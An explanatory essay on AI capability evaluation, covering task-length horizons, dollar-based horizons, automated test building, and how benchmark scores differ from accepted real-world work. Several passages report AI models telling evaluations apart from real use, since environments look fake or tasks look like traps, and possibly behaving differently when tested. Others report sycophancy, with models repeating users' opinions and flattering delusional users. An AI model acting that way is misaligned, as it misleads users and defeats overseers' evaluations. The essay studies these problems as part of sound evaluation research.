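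The exponential and logistic curves make very different predictions for tasks much longer than a model's 50 percent horizon. If a model succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks, the exponential curve predicts a 0.1 percent chance of success on a 160-hour task, while the logistic curve with β at 1 predicts 9 percent. The difference hardly affects a chart of 50 percent horizons, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether a model might occasionally complete a dangerous project that takes a person a month. Only results on tasks that long can show which curve is more accurate.

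Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that benchmark results can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. This objection applies to nearly all scores. A small rise in a score could mean a huge gain in ability, or almost none. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether progress is speeding up, because the answer depends on an arbitrary scale. Measuring tasks by the hours they take people was supposed to solve this problem by giving the scale a practical meaning, and it does for an employer who wants to know how much labour a model could replace on similar tasks. But a tenfold increase in human hours need not require ten times as much ability from a model, and each further tenfold increase need not even require the same improvement.

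### Measuring in dollars instead

METR has also proposed comparing how much people and AI systems spend to achieve the same result. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and human workers produce equal improvements. The agent produces more improvement than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The costs include human labour, model use and computing for experiments.

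METR estimated how much work went into the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two, in 82 recorded steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1 percent gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

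Six AI models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, as their apparent gains were noise. GPT-5.5 made training about 1 percent faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The contest's maintainer thought about 70 percent of the agents' ideas were usable, though many were not very original.

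This measure doesn't need a separate task for each length. Agents and people can work on the same problem with larger and larger budgets, and the score shows how much they achieve, not only whether they pass. An evaluator could use one such problem for years, as long as scores could still improve.

But the result depends heavily on the estimate of human costs. Suppose an agent quickly makes training 1.5 percent faster and then gets stuck. People catch up after spending $3,750 if each percent costs them $2,500, or $7,500 if it costs $5,000, so doubling the human cost doubles the agent's horizon. METR calls its cost estimate very uncertain. The contributors said that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed, which people rarely record. If improvements have become harder to find, an average over past steps underestimates what people would have to spend from the point where the agents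 started.

The expenditure horizon also mixes ability with prices. If a developer halves a model's price, its horizon can rise even though the model is no better at the work. This makes the measure useful to a company choosing between an agent and an engineer, but less useful for tracking capability. The method also works only where success comes in degrees and people have already done enough of the work for someone to estimate its cost. The NanoGPT contest met both conditions and had 82 recorded steps and contributors willing to discuss them, but few projects that take people months leave such a clear record.

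## Can AI systems build the evaluations?

People build test suites slowly, and models keep improving until the tests are too easy for them. If AI systems could build the tests, new ones might arrive as fast as new models. There are four ways to hand over some of the work. A model can write the test questions. Software can turn existing material, such as the history of a programming project, into tasks. People can design a family of tasks that they can make harder by changing a setting. Or people can keep building the tests themselves and use AI to work faster.

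Every task also needs a correct answer, or at least a reliable way to recognise one. If a model has to work out the answers itself, nobody can trust its test to measure a more capable model. Automation is therefore most promising for tasks that are easier to write than to solve.

### When posing is easier than solving

Suppose a billing program adds a late fee when a payment is more than 30 days overdue. The program has thousands of lines of code and passes all 500 of its tests. A model changes "more than 30" to "30 or more" and runs the tests again. One test, which covers a bill exactly 30 days overdue, now fails. The model then writes a short complaint that some customers pay the fee a day early. The model being evaluated gets the damaged program and the complaint, and passes if its repair makes all 500 tests succeed.

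An AI system can create a debugging test by changing one line of a working program and keeping the original. The model being tested has to find that line among thousands. The system could even plant a bug that it couldn't find itself, because the correct answer comes from the people who wrote the working program and its tests. A test like this can therefore measure models more capable than the system that created it.

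The method has some weaknesses. The author has to discard any bug that makes no test fail, and those may be the hardest to notice. An examinee that saw the original program in training may restore the line from memory. Planted bugs may also differ from accidental ones, which often come from a programmer misunderstanding how the parts of a program fit together.

Now suppose the model writes two research plans and labels one of them as the more promising. Writing the plans is easy, but the label is only the author's opinion, and forming a good opinion is the very ability the test should measure. If the author picks the better plan 70 percent of the time, the test gives these scores:

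| Examinee | How often it picks the better plan | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|
| The author itself | 70% | 100% |
| A better judge that makes unrelated mistakes | 90% | 66% |
| A perfect judge | 100% | 70% |

The weakest judge gets the highest score. The second row is the sum of the cases where both are right (0.7 × 0.9) and those where both are wrong (0.3 × 0.1). Writing more pairs of plans would make the scores more precise but no less misleading.

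The author could instead take a sound plan, remove its control group and ask the examinee to find the flaw. Writing the question is then easier than answering it, as with the bug. But this tests whether a model can spot a planted flaw, and a model that does this well may still be bad at choosing between two sound plans.

The builder of an evaluation doesn't always need to know the answers. For Epoch AI's benchmark of open math problems, each contributor writes a program that can verify a solution nobody has found yet. Such a test can measure abilities that none of its makers have. But Greg Burnham doesn't think AI systems are very good at finding suitable problems for the benchmark.

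Some tasks are easy to write but hard to grade. In a March 2026 note for METR, Nikola Jurkovic describes asking Claude Opus 4.6 to rebuild two commercial card games, Slay the Spire and Balatro, as text-based programs. The request fits in one sentence, and the original games show what the result should do. But there are no exact outputs to compare, so someone has to play the new versions to find out how faithful they are.

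### Models that write the questions

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) was an early large attempt to automate the writing of evaluations. The researchers described a trait, such as a willingness to take risks, and had a model write statements that someone with the trait would or wouldn't agree with. Models also filtered out poor examples. The researchers made 154 sets of questions, and crowd workers who checked samples agreed with 90 to 100 percent of the labels. They also found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them.

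The labels were reliable because they were part of the instructions. A researcher who asks for a statement that a risk-taker would agree with knows the correct label before the model writes anything. But these questions measure what a model tends to say. A question that tests what a model can do needs a correct answer, and whoever writes the question may get the answer wrong.

*AutoBencher* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces this risk by giving the model that writes the questions information that the model being tested lacks. The writer can read an encyclopedia article for a history question or use mathematical software for a calculation. This lets it test knowledge it doesn't have, as long as the answer is in its documents or its software can compute it. The system also looks for topics on which models do badly and writes more questions about them. Models made about 22 percent more errors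 on its questions than on existing benchmarks.

Searching for questions that models get wrong also finds questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose an author writes 1,000 questions and gets the key wrong on 50 of them. A model that answers 95 percent of the sound questions correctly will miss about 48 of those and be marked wrong on the 50 bad ones. If the author keeps only the questions the model failed, about half of the resulting "hard" test will have wrong keys. If the model answers 99 percent of the sound questions correctly, the share rises to 84 percent.

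People can fix this by checking only the questions that models fail. In the example, they would check about 98 questions for the weaker model and 60 for the stronger one, instead of all 1,000. But these questions take the most expertise to check.

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) gives the model that writes the evaluation more freedom. This model, acting as a scientist, invents a task and writes it as code, with instructions and a scoring method. Another model, or a copy of the same one, attempts the task. The result goes into an archive that the scientist consults before inventing a new task. Lu and colleagues used this loop to produce thousands of tasks for models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, then grouped the tasks into dozens of areas of strength and weakness. In surveys, people's judgments of the results largely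 agreed with the automatic scores.

This works well for discovering abilities and failures that nobody thought to test. It works less well for finding the limits of a model that is better than the scientist, because a language model often has to judge the attempts. The surveys also can't show that the scoring works on tasks too hard for the people who took part.

Anthropic's Bloom, released in December 2025, automates a similar process but tests behaviour, not capability. A researcher describes a behaviour, such as flattering a user who holds delusional beliefs. One model analyses the description and another invents situations that might bring the behaviour out. Bloom then plays through the situations with the model under test, and a judge model scores the transcripts. To check the method, Anthropic used instructions to make models behave oddly in ten ways. Bloom distinguished the altered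 model from the ordinary one in nine cases. The best judge model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores, where 1 would mean that both ranked the transcripts in the same order.

Bloom measures how often a model does something in situations that Bloom generates. A model that rarely does something in these situations may still be able to do it. The result also doesn't carry over to real use if the model notices that the situation is artificial. For a November 2026 METR note, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents explore 19 evaluations of models' alignment (whether they behave as intended) and 36 of their capabilities. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. Generating more scenarios won't help if they all contain the same clue. But AI could help people check evaluations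 by looking for such clues in existing tests, as the agents in this study did.

### Turning existing work into tasks

Software can build an evaluation without relying on a model's answers by using work people have already done. To build the original SWE-bench, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 changes that programmers had made to 12 public Python projects. For each suitable change, their software restored the project to its earlier state and used the original bug report as the instructions. It kept the task only if at least one test failed before the programmer's change and passed after it. That left 2,294 tasks, or about 2.5 percent of the changes.

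The programmers supplied the correct answers, so the tasks can be far too hard for the software that collected them to solve. But the tasks can't easily go beyond what people have already done and published. Published fixes are also likely to end up in training data.

*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) gets many more tasks out of each project by adding bugs to its code. It sets up a working copy of a project once, then uses models and simple editing rules to break it in many ways. It keeps the changes that make existing tests fail. The researchers produced about 50,000 tasks from 128 projects, nearly 400 per project. They wanted the tasks mainly for training models, but the method works equally well for building evaluations.

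*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) deals with contamination by continually collecting new code changes, so that evaluators can use bugs fixed after a model's training ended. The researchers collected more than 21,000 tasks, using a language model to work out how to install each project, which people used to do by hand. The 2026 pipeline that turns vibe-coding sessions into benchmarks extends the approach to work people did with AI.

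With this many tasks, checking takes longer than building. If a person needs half an hour to check a task, 21,000 tasks take 10,500 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Checking a random sample of 400 takes only 200 hours. If 10 percent of the sample is faulty, the faulty share of the whole collection is probably between about 7 and 13 percent. Evaluators can use this to judge how far the average score might be off, but not to explain a failure on a task nobody checked or to show that a model succeeds 99 percent of the time.

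Evaluations built by software also have the same gaps as their source material. For example, a project's maintainers may apply standards that its tests don't check, and an automated pipeline can copy a standard only if someone wrote it down.

### Tasks with a difficulty setting

A builder can also write a program that produces tasks of any difficulty. For example, the program could multiply two prime numbers and give the examinee the product to factor. The program already has the answer because it chose the primes, and the grader only has to multiply the examinee's numbers to check them. The task is easy when the primes are short. A laptop can also produce a task with primes of several hundred digits in seconds, but nobody knows how to solve it in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

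A task that can be made harder isn't necessarily a useful test. If the task is to factor the product of two primes, every model with a calculator passes when the primes are short, and every model fails when they are long enough. The scores distinguish models only at lengths in between, and that range may be narrow. A model that learns a better method or gains a new tool can also suddenly go from failing most difficulty settings to passing all of them.

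Other settings only make a task longer. If a model makes a fatal mistake in a fraction ε of its steps, its chance of completing *n* steps is

P(success) = (1 − ε)ⁿ

A model that makes an error on one step in a thousand has a 50 percent chance of completing 693 steps without an error. To have the same chance on 6,930 steps, it has to cut its error rate to one in ten thousand. A builder can use such a task for a long time, because they can always make it longer. But the task measures only how reliably a model repeats one kind of step, and it may become more reliable without learning to do anything new.

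MirrorCode, in which models rebuild existing programs, was designed so that builders could raise the difficulty by choosing bigger programs. Tom Adamczewski said on Epoch AI's podcast that he had long wanted a category of tasks in which builders could keep the same setup and raise the difficulty almost without limit. Bigger programs have more complicated designs as well as more steps, so increasing program size does more than lengthen the work. The original program supplies the correct outputs, so builders can add a program without knowing how to write it.

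The tasks cover a useful range of difficulty so far. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, all the models tested could reliably rebuild the small programs, but none could rebuild any of the large ones. Even failed attempts usually passed at least 90 percent of the tests. The success rate across all tasks was 56 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, 44 percent for GPT-5.5 and 32 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

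Raising the difficulty costs the builder little but makes the test expensive to run. When Adamczewski spoke, one of MirrorCode's hardest targets was Pkl, a programming language that Apple released in 2024, which has roughly 100,000 lines of code. The best systems couldn't finish programs of that size even with a billion tokens. He guessed that they would succeed with more, but he was very unsure.

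Adamczewski gave another example from Anthropic, where the researcher Nicholas Carlini had Claude build a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Adamczewski's impression is that Carlini stopped mostly on gut feeling, when attempts to make the compiler faster kept introducing bugs, though Carlini may have reached his limit of about $20,000 of computing. An evaluator could make the task much harder by adding one sentence to the instructions, asking for a compiler as efficient as GCC, a standard one that people have improved for decades. But nobody knows how much the evaluator would have to spend before a failure was evidence that the AI couldn't do the task.

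A setting also doesn't measure how long a task would take a person, since doubling the number of lines may more than double the work. Builders can time people on the small versions and extrapolate, but the estimates are least certain for the large versions, which are needed to test the best models.

### How much faster AI makes human builders

AI systems already help people write graders, set up software and find mistakes. Adamczewski calls language models "a pretty essential tool" for most of his technical work. When pressed for a number, he guessed that they double the speed of building a benchmark. He stressed that he was very uncertain, partly because METR's research has shown that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds up their work. In a METR trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

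Burnham thinks the speed-up is moderate for Epoch's open math problems. Some contributors use AI to write their verification programs, but coming up with a problem is still the bottleneck.

Other evidence on AI's effect on technical work doesn't settle how much it speeds up benchmark building. In a February 2026 note for METR, Amy Deng studied 5,305 records of its technical staff working with Claude Code to see whether such records could set an upper limit on the productivity gain. Estimates from these records are likely to overstate the gain, because people tend to give AI the tasks that suit it, including some they would otherwise have skipped. Thomas Kwa, also of METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. He argues that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents make individual researchers there more than twice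 as productive. Eight times as much code therefore needn't mean that a project finishes eight times as fast, and Kwa's estimate isn't specific to building tests.

Even a reliable twofold speed-up in programming would speed up the whole project by less. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*)

A hypothetical suite of 50 tasks, each needing 40 hours of design, 10 hours of checking and two 32-hour human baselines, would take 2,000 + 500 + 3,200 = 5,700 hours of work. If AI halved the design time, the total would fall to 4,700 hours, a speed-up of only about 1.2 times. If AI did all the design instantly, checking and baselines would still take people 3,700 hours, a speed-up of about 1.5 times. Without baselines, halving the design time would cut the work from 2,500 hours to 1,500, a speed-up of about 1.7 times.

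Models improve while an evaluation is being built, so finishing sooner does more than reduce spending on wages. A team that finishes in half the time can aim for much shorter tasks, which also need shorter baselines.

Extra workers don't always save calendar time, though. A few more engineers would have helped Adamczewski's small team, but he is unsure whether a team of 20 would gain as much from growing to 50 or 100. Using AI agents as extra engineers might not save time either if everyone is waiting for one person to approve the tasks.

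### When models design the whole evaluation

For the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, METR also had models design new AI evaluations, which its researchers scored. METR employees considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America, which relies on MIT Technology Review's report. Another summary of METR's announcement uses the phrase "borderline-useful", so it is unclear how close the best designs came to being useful.

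In 2022, crowd workers gave high marks to model-written questions, but they only checked whether statements matched traits that researchers had already chosen. Someone who designs an evaluation has to decide what is worth measuring, find a task that measures it, foresee how a model might cheat, and ask whether the result would change anyone's mind. These decisions have more in common with choosing a research direction than with writing questions.

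METR's staff are also demanding judges, because they have spent years building evaluations and may have no use for a sound design if they already have a better one. The result would be easier to interpret if they also scored human proposals, without knowing who or what had written each proposal. A series of rejected AI designs would be much less surprising if METR's researchers found only one in twenty of their colleagues' ideas useful than if they found half of them useful.

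The number of designs matters too. If none out of 10 was useful, the true rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. If none out of 50 was useful, the rate is probably below 6 percent. A low rate could be acceptable if reviewing were quick. At 5 percent and one hour per review, finding a useful design would take an expert 20 hours on average, which may be less than the expert needs to come up with one. But as models write more convincing proposals, each bad one may take longer to reject.

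Builders may not need models to supply ideas for evaluations. Burnham argues that a benchmark can be made whenever someone spends half a day trying to get an AI system to do a practical task and fails. Many people use AI at work, so such failures must be common. A model could then turn a failure into a task, which is closer to what the automated pipelines already do. This works if the user can say what success would have looked like. Often they can't, or the system failed because they explained the task badly.

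### Checking what models build

Builders of automated evaluations can use models to write tasks and to do some of the reviewing. This partly addresses critics' worry that people will have to review everything a model produces instead of writing tasks. Builders can have several models solve each task and accept the answer key if most of the models agree with it. This works well for easy and medium tasks. If no model agrees with the key, the task may be too hard for all of them or the key may be wrong. Model agreement therefore can't validate the tasks that evaluators of the newest models need most, which are those that no model can solve yet.

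When a bug is planted in a working program, the builder knows a repair exists even if no model can find it, and can confirm this by restoring the original line. Because the answer exists before the task does, people need to do much less checking. Someone may still have to check that the complaint describes the bug clearly, but she doesn't have to solve the task.

A model that writes a test may also leave out topics it doesn't know exist. Suppose 20 percent of a subject is unfamiliar to both the model writing the test and the model taking it, and the model taking it answers 90 percent of questions about the rest correctly. If it fails everything unfamiliar, its real success rate is 72 percent, but it will score 90 percent on the test. Checking the questions for errors won't reveal the omission, because the questions that were included are all sound.

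Builders can reduce this risk by using models from several developers to write the tasks, though models trained on similar data may share some of the same gaps. Starting from documents or software projects is safer, because the model then has less influence over which subjects are covered. Human builders have blind spots too, and a system that generates thousands of tasks may test abilities they missed. Automated tests can therefore be a useful addition to human-built ones, even if they would be a poor replacement.

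### Which conditions automation relaxes

Of the six conditions for measurement, automation helps most with the first, a sufficient supply of tasks. The supply grows most in programming and mathematics, where builders can create tasks by planting bugs, reusing old fixes or raising a difficulty setting. Builders can also replace leaked tasks faster, which helps with contamination, but less so if the new tasks come from public code that models were already trained on.

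Getting a test ready in time also becomes easier, especially with a family of tasks whose difficulty can be adjusted. A builder can prepare harder versions in advance and start using them when models pass the current ones. Preparing hand-written tasks that early would mean paying for work that might go unused for a year.

Evaluators get a grader without extra work only when the correct answer comes with the task or a program can recognise it. For a research plan, a model can write both the question and the rubric, but the evaluator still has to find someone whose judgment is better than the model's.

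Automation helps least with human baselines. A model can estimate how long a person would need, as Claude Opus 4.6 did for the NanoGPT contest, but someone has to time people on similar tasks to check the estimates. A model also needs just as many tools and tokens to take a test that an AI system wrote. Since automation makes long and difficult tasks cheaper to produce, evaluators may end up spending more on running them.

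## How far do benchmark scores differ from performance in real work?

Suppose a software company is considering an AI agent to fix bugs. On a benchmark, 70 percent of the agent's repairs pass the tests. On the company's own bugs, its engineers would accept 40 percent of them. After a year of using the agent, the company releases new versions 10 percent more often. The first figure is a measured score, the second is what the agent can do on the real task, and the third is the effect of using it.

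All three figures can be correct at once, but people often mistake one for another. A benchmark score of 70 percent doesn't mean the agent will fix 70 percent of the company's bugs. Nor is the agent useless because releases rose by only 10 percent, since releases depend on more than its ability to fix bugs. The company may have been short of testers, for example, so faster repairs didn't help much.

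The second figure is also the hardest to find. Records of real use show how often an agent succeeded for particular people, who may have described a task badly or not given the agent a tool it needed. Like benchmarks, these records can therefore understate what an agent can do.

### Errors that raise a score and errors that lower it

| Source of error | Effect on the score | Size in one case |
|---|---|---|
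| Tasks are cleaner than real work | Too high | Varies with the work |
| The model saw the answers in training | Too high | Seldom known |
| Tests accept work that a reviewer would reject | Too high | About 24 points on SWE-bench Verified |
| Tests reject correct work | Too low | Up to about 16 points on SWE-bench Verified |
| The token budget is too small | Too low | About 12 points on FrontierMath |
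| The scaffold lacks something the model needs | Too low | 37 points on ARC-AGI-3 |

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which can push a score in either direction.

These errors can cancel out. Suppose a model would succeed at 50 percent of some real work. Clean tasks add 8 points to its score, contamination adds 5 and lenient tests add 10, while a missing tool subtracts 12 and faulty tests subtract 9. The score is 52 percent, only 2 points too high. If the evaluator then replaces the lenient tests with expert reviewers and changes nothing else, the score falls to 42 percent, which is 8 points too low even though the grading has improved.

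An evaluator therefore can't assume that a benchmark score is too high just because the tests are lenient. Studies that apply two standards to the same work are helpful because any difference between the results comes from the standard alone.

### From passing tests to accepted work

SWE-bench Verified is well suited to comparing benchmark scores with real work because it uses bugs from real software projects. Epoch AI explains that the grader runs the tests that failed because of the bug, along with others that passed before the fix and should still pass. Maintainers also apply standards that neither set of tests checks.

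In the study mentioned earlier, METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 repairs by five models. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI system had written each repair. They also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had already adopted, and accepted only 68 percent. Maintainers evidently disagree with one another, or with their own past decisions, so some of the rejected AI repairs may have been good enough too.

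METR reports the gap between test scores and acceptance in two ways. The models' test scores were on average 34.9 percentage points higher than the share of bugs for which maintainers accepted the repair. If acceptance is expressed as a percentage of the human rate, the gap is 24.2 points. These two gaps are enough to recover the averages behind them. If *A* is the average test score and *M* is the average share accepted, then

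*A* − *M* = 34.9

*A* − *M* / 0.68 = 24.2

The solution is *A* ≈ 58 and *M* ≈ 23, so maintainers accepted about 39 percent of the repairs that passed the tests. A model that passes the tests on 60 percent of bugs would then have

60% × 0.39 ≈ 24%

of its repairs accepted as submitted. Dividing by the human rate of 0.68 gives about 35 percent. A maintainer who wants to know how many repairs she could use without changes should look at the 24 percent. The 35 percent is better for comparing the model with people, because it allows for the fact that reviewers reject some good human work too.

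The second figure is uncertain because it depends on only 47 human repairs. The true acceptance rate for human work could be from about 55 to 81 percent, so the model's adjusted result could be from about 29 to 43 percent, even if everything else in the calculation were exact.

The conversion also works best for models like those in the study, and the newest of these was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025. Newer models may write code that maintainers like better. For a model that scores 90 percent, multiplying by the same ratios gives an adjusted rate of 52 percent, while subtracting the average gap gives 66 percent. The study gives no strong reason to prefer either method.

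Maintainers rejected some repairs because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code, which the tests should have caught. They rejected others that worked but were badly written, which the tests weren't designed to check. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the share of accepted repairs barely rose, but many more of the rejected ones had no fault more serious than poor code quality. A developer could probably fix much of that with better instructions.

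The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, because they had a single attempt and couldn't respond to a review, as a human programmer usually would. But maintainers ignored the usual requirement that a repair come with its own tests, which made the comparison easier for the models.

METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every repair that failed the tests. To check this, maintainers reviewed failed repairs for 27 bugs and found a valid repair for only one of the bugs. This result can be consistent with OpenAI's audit, which found faulty tests in most of the problems it examined, because even if a test would reject some correct repairs, the repairs that models submitted and the test rejected may all have been incorrect.

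The evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker than the evidence that it exists. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR kept only the models that led the benchmark at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap itself appeared in all three projects, but in one of them, scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

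All of these repairs were small. The human versions changed about 17 lines of code on average, while the human versions in an earlier METR comparison of 18 tasks changed more than 500. A programmer making a large change has more chances to do something a maintainer dislikes, so the 39 percent may overstate performance on large changes.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

AI companies can also look at how often agents succeed in the companies' own work. OpenAI reports that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate without help rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

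These rates are far lower than you would expect from METR's chart. If GPT-6 Astra has a 50 percent horizon of about 40 hours on METR's tasks, and β is 1, it should succeed on about 93 percent of tasks that take a person three hours. The two sets of figures measure different things, and the mix of models that OpenAI's researchers used in October can't explain much of the gap.

| | METR's time horizons | OpenAI's internal tasks |
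|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity | Whatever researchers ask coding agents to do |
| Who decides on success | Mostly programs | An AI classifier that looks for evidence of the outcome |
| Human time | Timed attempts or estimates | Estimates |
| Human help | None | Allowed in the September figures, not in the November ones |

Success rates vary widely with the kind of task. Agents did well at monitoring training runs, as noted earlier, but succeeded at only 35 percent of tasks that involved launching them. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian-language account of the same data, reports success rates of 72 percent for answering technical questions and 29 percent for building environments to train and evaluate models. An average for "research tasks" therefore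 depends heavily on how many tasks of each kind researchers give the agents.

Human help matters almost as much. In its September account, OpenAI reported that a person had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Suppose agents finish 60 of 100 long tasks, and people step in on 35 of those 60. The success rate is 60 percent with help and 25 percent without it. The 25 percent may understate the agents' ability, since they might have recovered alone in some of the 35 cases. But a company that wants to leave agents running overnight should plan for 25 percent.

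The September figures also leave out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. If 35 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 25 are unclear, the reported success rate is 35 / 75 = 47 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35 to 60 percent. Work without a clear outcome is common in research, and benchmarks tend to omit it too, so internal data may share some of their bias towards checkable tasks.

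### Naam's case against the charts

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, uses such data to argue that charts like METR's are "badly misleading" about both present capabilities and future growth. He calculates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks about nine minutes long at Google, which released similar data with its Gemini 4 Argon model, and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. If agents followed the benchmark trend, the task length would be 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

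Naam extrapolates the benchmark side of this comparison. The last 80 percent horizon on the METR chart he uses is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. For newer models, he uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points on the index. For OpenAI, this gives 33 × 16 minutes, or about 9 hours. That is plausible, since a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours implies an 80 percent horizon of about 10 hours if β is 1.

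Part of the gap comes from METR and OpenAI counting different people's time. METR's task lengths reflect how long a generally skilled programmer needs, while an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates are closer to the expert's time, this could reduce the 33-fold gap to about 3.3-fold, or to 11-fold if experts are only three times as fast. Naam acknowledges this difference but concludes that it is too small to explain his results.

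The choice of an 80 percent success rate also matters, because a few impossible requests can shorten the 80 percent horizon much more than the 50 percent horizon. Suppose a model's chance of success follows METR's curve with β at 1, but 10 percent of the requests it receives are too ambiguous for anyone to complete. To succeed at 80 percent of all requests, it has to succeed at 89 percent of the rest. The ambiguous requests cut its 80 percent horizon in half but its 50 percent horizon by only a fifth. If 20 percent of requests were impossible, it would have no 80 percent horizon.

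Naam therefore raises OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for errors in the agents' tools. The adjustment makes the comparison fairer, but nobody knows exactly how common such requests are. An employer may prefer the unadjusted figure because working out what a vague request means is part of many jobs.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough estimate of how much the choice of success rate matters. The estimates in the table come from placing each range of task lengths at its geometric midpoint, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and drawing the type of curve METR uses through the two points.

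| Month in 2026 | Success at 2 to 4 hours | Success at 4 to 8 hours | Estimated 50% horizon | Estimated 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

The 50 percent horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months. That is slightly slower than the 3.6-month doubling time reported for METR's new chart. The 80 percent horizon grew by only about a third. At that pace, it would take around a year and a half to double.

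The October estimate of 16 minutes happens to match Naam's, though he makes adjustments that this calculation omits. Two points are too few to determine a curve, and the 80 percent horizons lie far outside the range of the data. The 50 percent horizon for October is the most reliable of the four estimates because it falls within the two-to-four-hour range.

Naam's argument depends more on how fast real-world horizons grow than on the size of the gap. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If real-world horizons grew as fast as benchmark horizons, doubling every 3.6 months, agents in real work would reach today's benchmark horizon in about 18 months. The charts would then show the right direction but put the progress too early. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts.

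The rough estimates support his view of the 80 percent horizon. They also suggest that agents are getting better at long tasks without becoming reliable at short ones. This slow progress matters to anyone who needs dependable help. But a developer that can run many attempts and discard the bad ones may care more about the 50 percent horizon, where progress looks much closer to METR's trend.

### Selection in the companies' data

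Records of real work also have a selection problem, because researchers choose which tasks to give to agents. OpenAI warned that some of its agents' improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026).

Changing the mix of tasks can have a large effect on the overall success rate. Suppose agents succeed at 79 percent of monitoring tasks and 25 percent of tasks that involve writing code for the systems that run finished models. If 30 percent of the tasks are monitoring and the rest are coding, the overall success rate is 41 percent. If monitoring's share rises to 60 percent, the overall rate is 57 percent, although the agents are no better at either kind of work.

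There are signs that something like this happened. In September, OpenAI reported that the use of agents for technical help and for monitoring runs rose sharply between January and August. Both kinds of work had high success rates in the later data. But OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate. Without knowing how many tasks of each kind there were, outsiders can't tell which change had the larger effect.

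How researchers choose tasks could also hide progress. If they always choose tasks that they expect agents to complete about half the time, the success rate will stay near 50 percent however much the agents improve. Researchers may also combine simple jobs into larger requests as agents get better, so the remaining short requests are unusually awkward. This might explain some of the slow growth in the 80 percent horizon, though nobody has shown that it does.

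A company could separate these effects by saving a random sample of one month's tasks, with the code and data as they were at the time, and giving the same tasks to later models. The sample would work like a benchmark but keep the messiness of the original requests. It would still exclude work that researchers never give to agents. For example, high-level planning makes up a tiny share of what OpenAI's agents write, so their success rates are weak evidence of how well they plan.

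Defenders of benchmarks can also reply that a narrow test supports narrow claims. Greg Burnham said on Epoch AI's podcast that models that do well on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, can answer other questions of the same kind, but that it is a mistake to conclude they can do the work of someone with a PhD in science. Similarly, METR's chart can accurately show that a model completes well-specified software tasks that take people a week, even if the model often fails at three-hour jobs inside OpenAI.

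This reply answers criticism of the benchmark, but not of the forecasts based on it. Naam grants that the charts may be right about the tasks they cover. His argument is strongest against using METR's trend to predict when AI systems will do most AI research alone. His comparison gives good reason to doubt any forecast that treats a week of work on METR's tasks as equivalent to a week of ordinary research. It gives weaker evidence about how long the difference between the two will last, because the OpenAI data cover less than a year and the tasks in them keep changing.

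### From success at a task to effects on output

Even an accurate success rate doesn't show how much difference an agent makes. A person has to write the request and check the result, and has to do the work herself if the agent fails. In a simple case,

time saved per task = *p* × *T* − *c*

where *p* is the agent's success rate, *T* is the time the person would need and *c* is the time she spends giving instructions and checking. For a three-hour task with a success rate of 46 percent, she saves about 53 minutes on average if *c* is half an hour. If *c* is an hour and a half, she loses 7 minutes. The agent is equally capable in both cases.

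An agent that succeeds only a quarter of the time can be useful if its mistakes are easy to spot, but well-hidden mistakes can make even a more capable agent a waste of time. METR suggests that the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers may help explain why programmers in its early-2025 trial worked more slowly with AI. At the time, the leading models could pass the tests on 40 to 52 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks.

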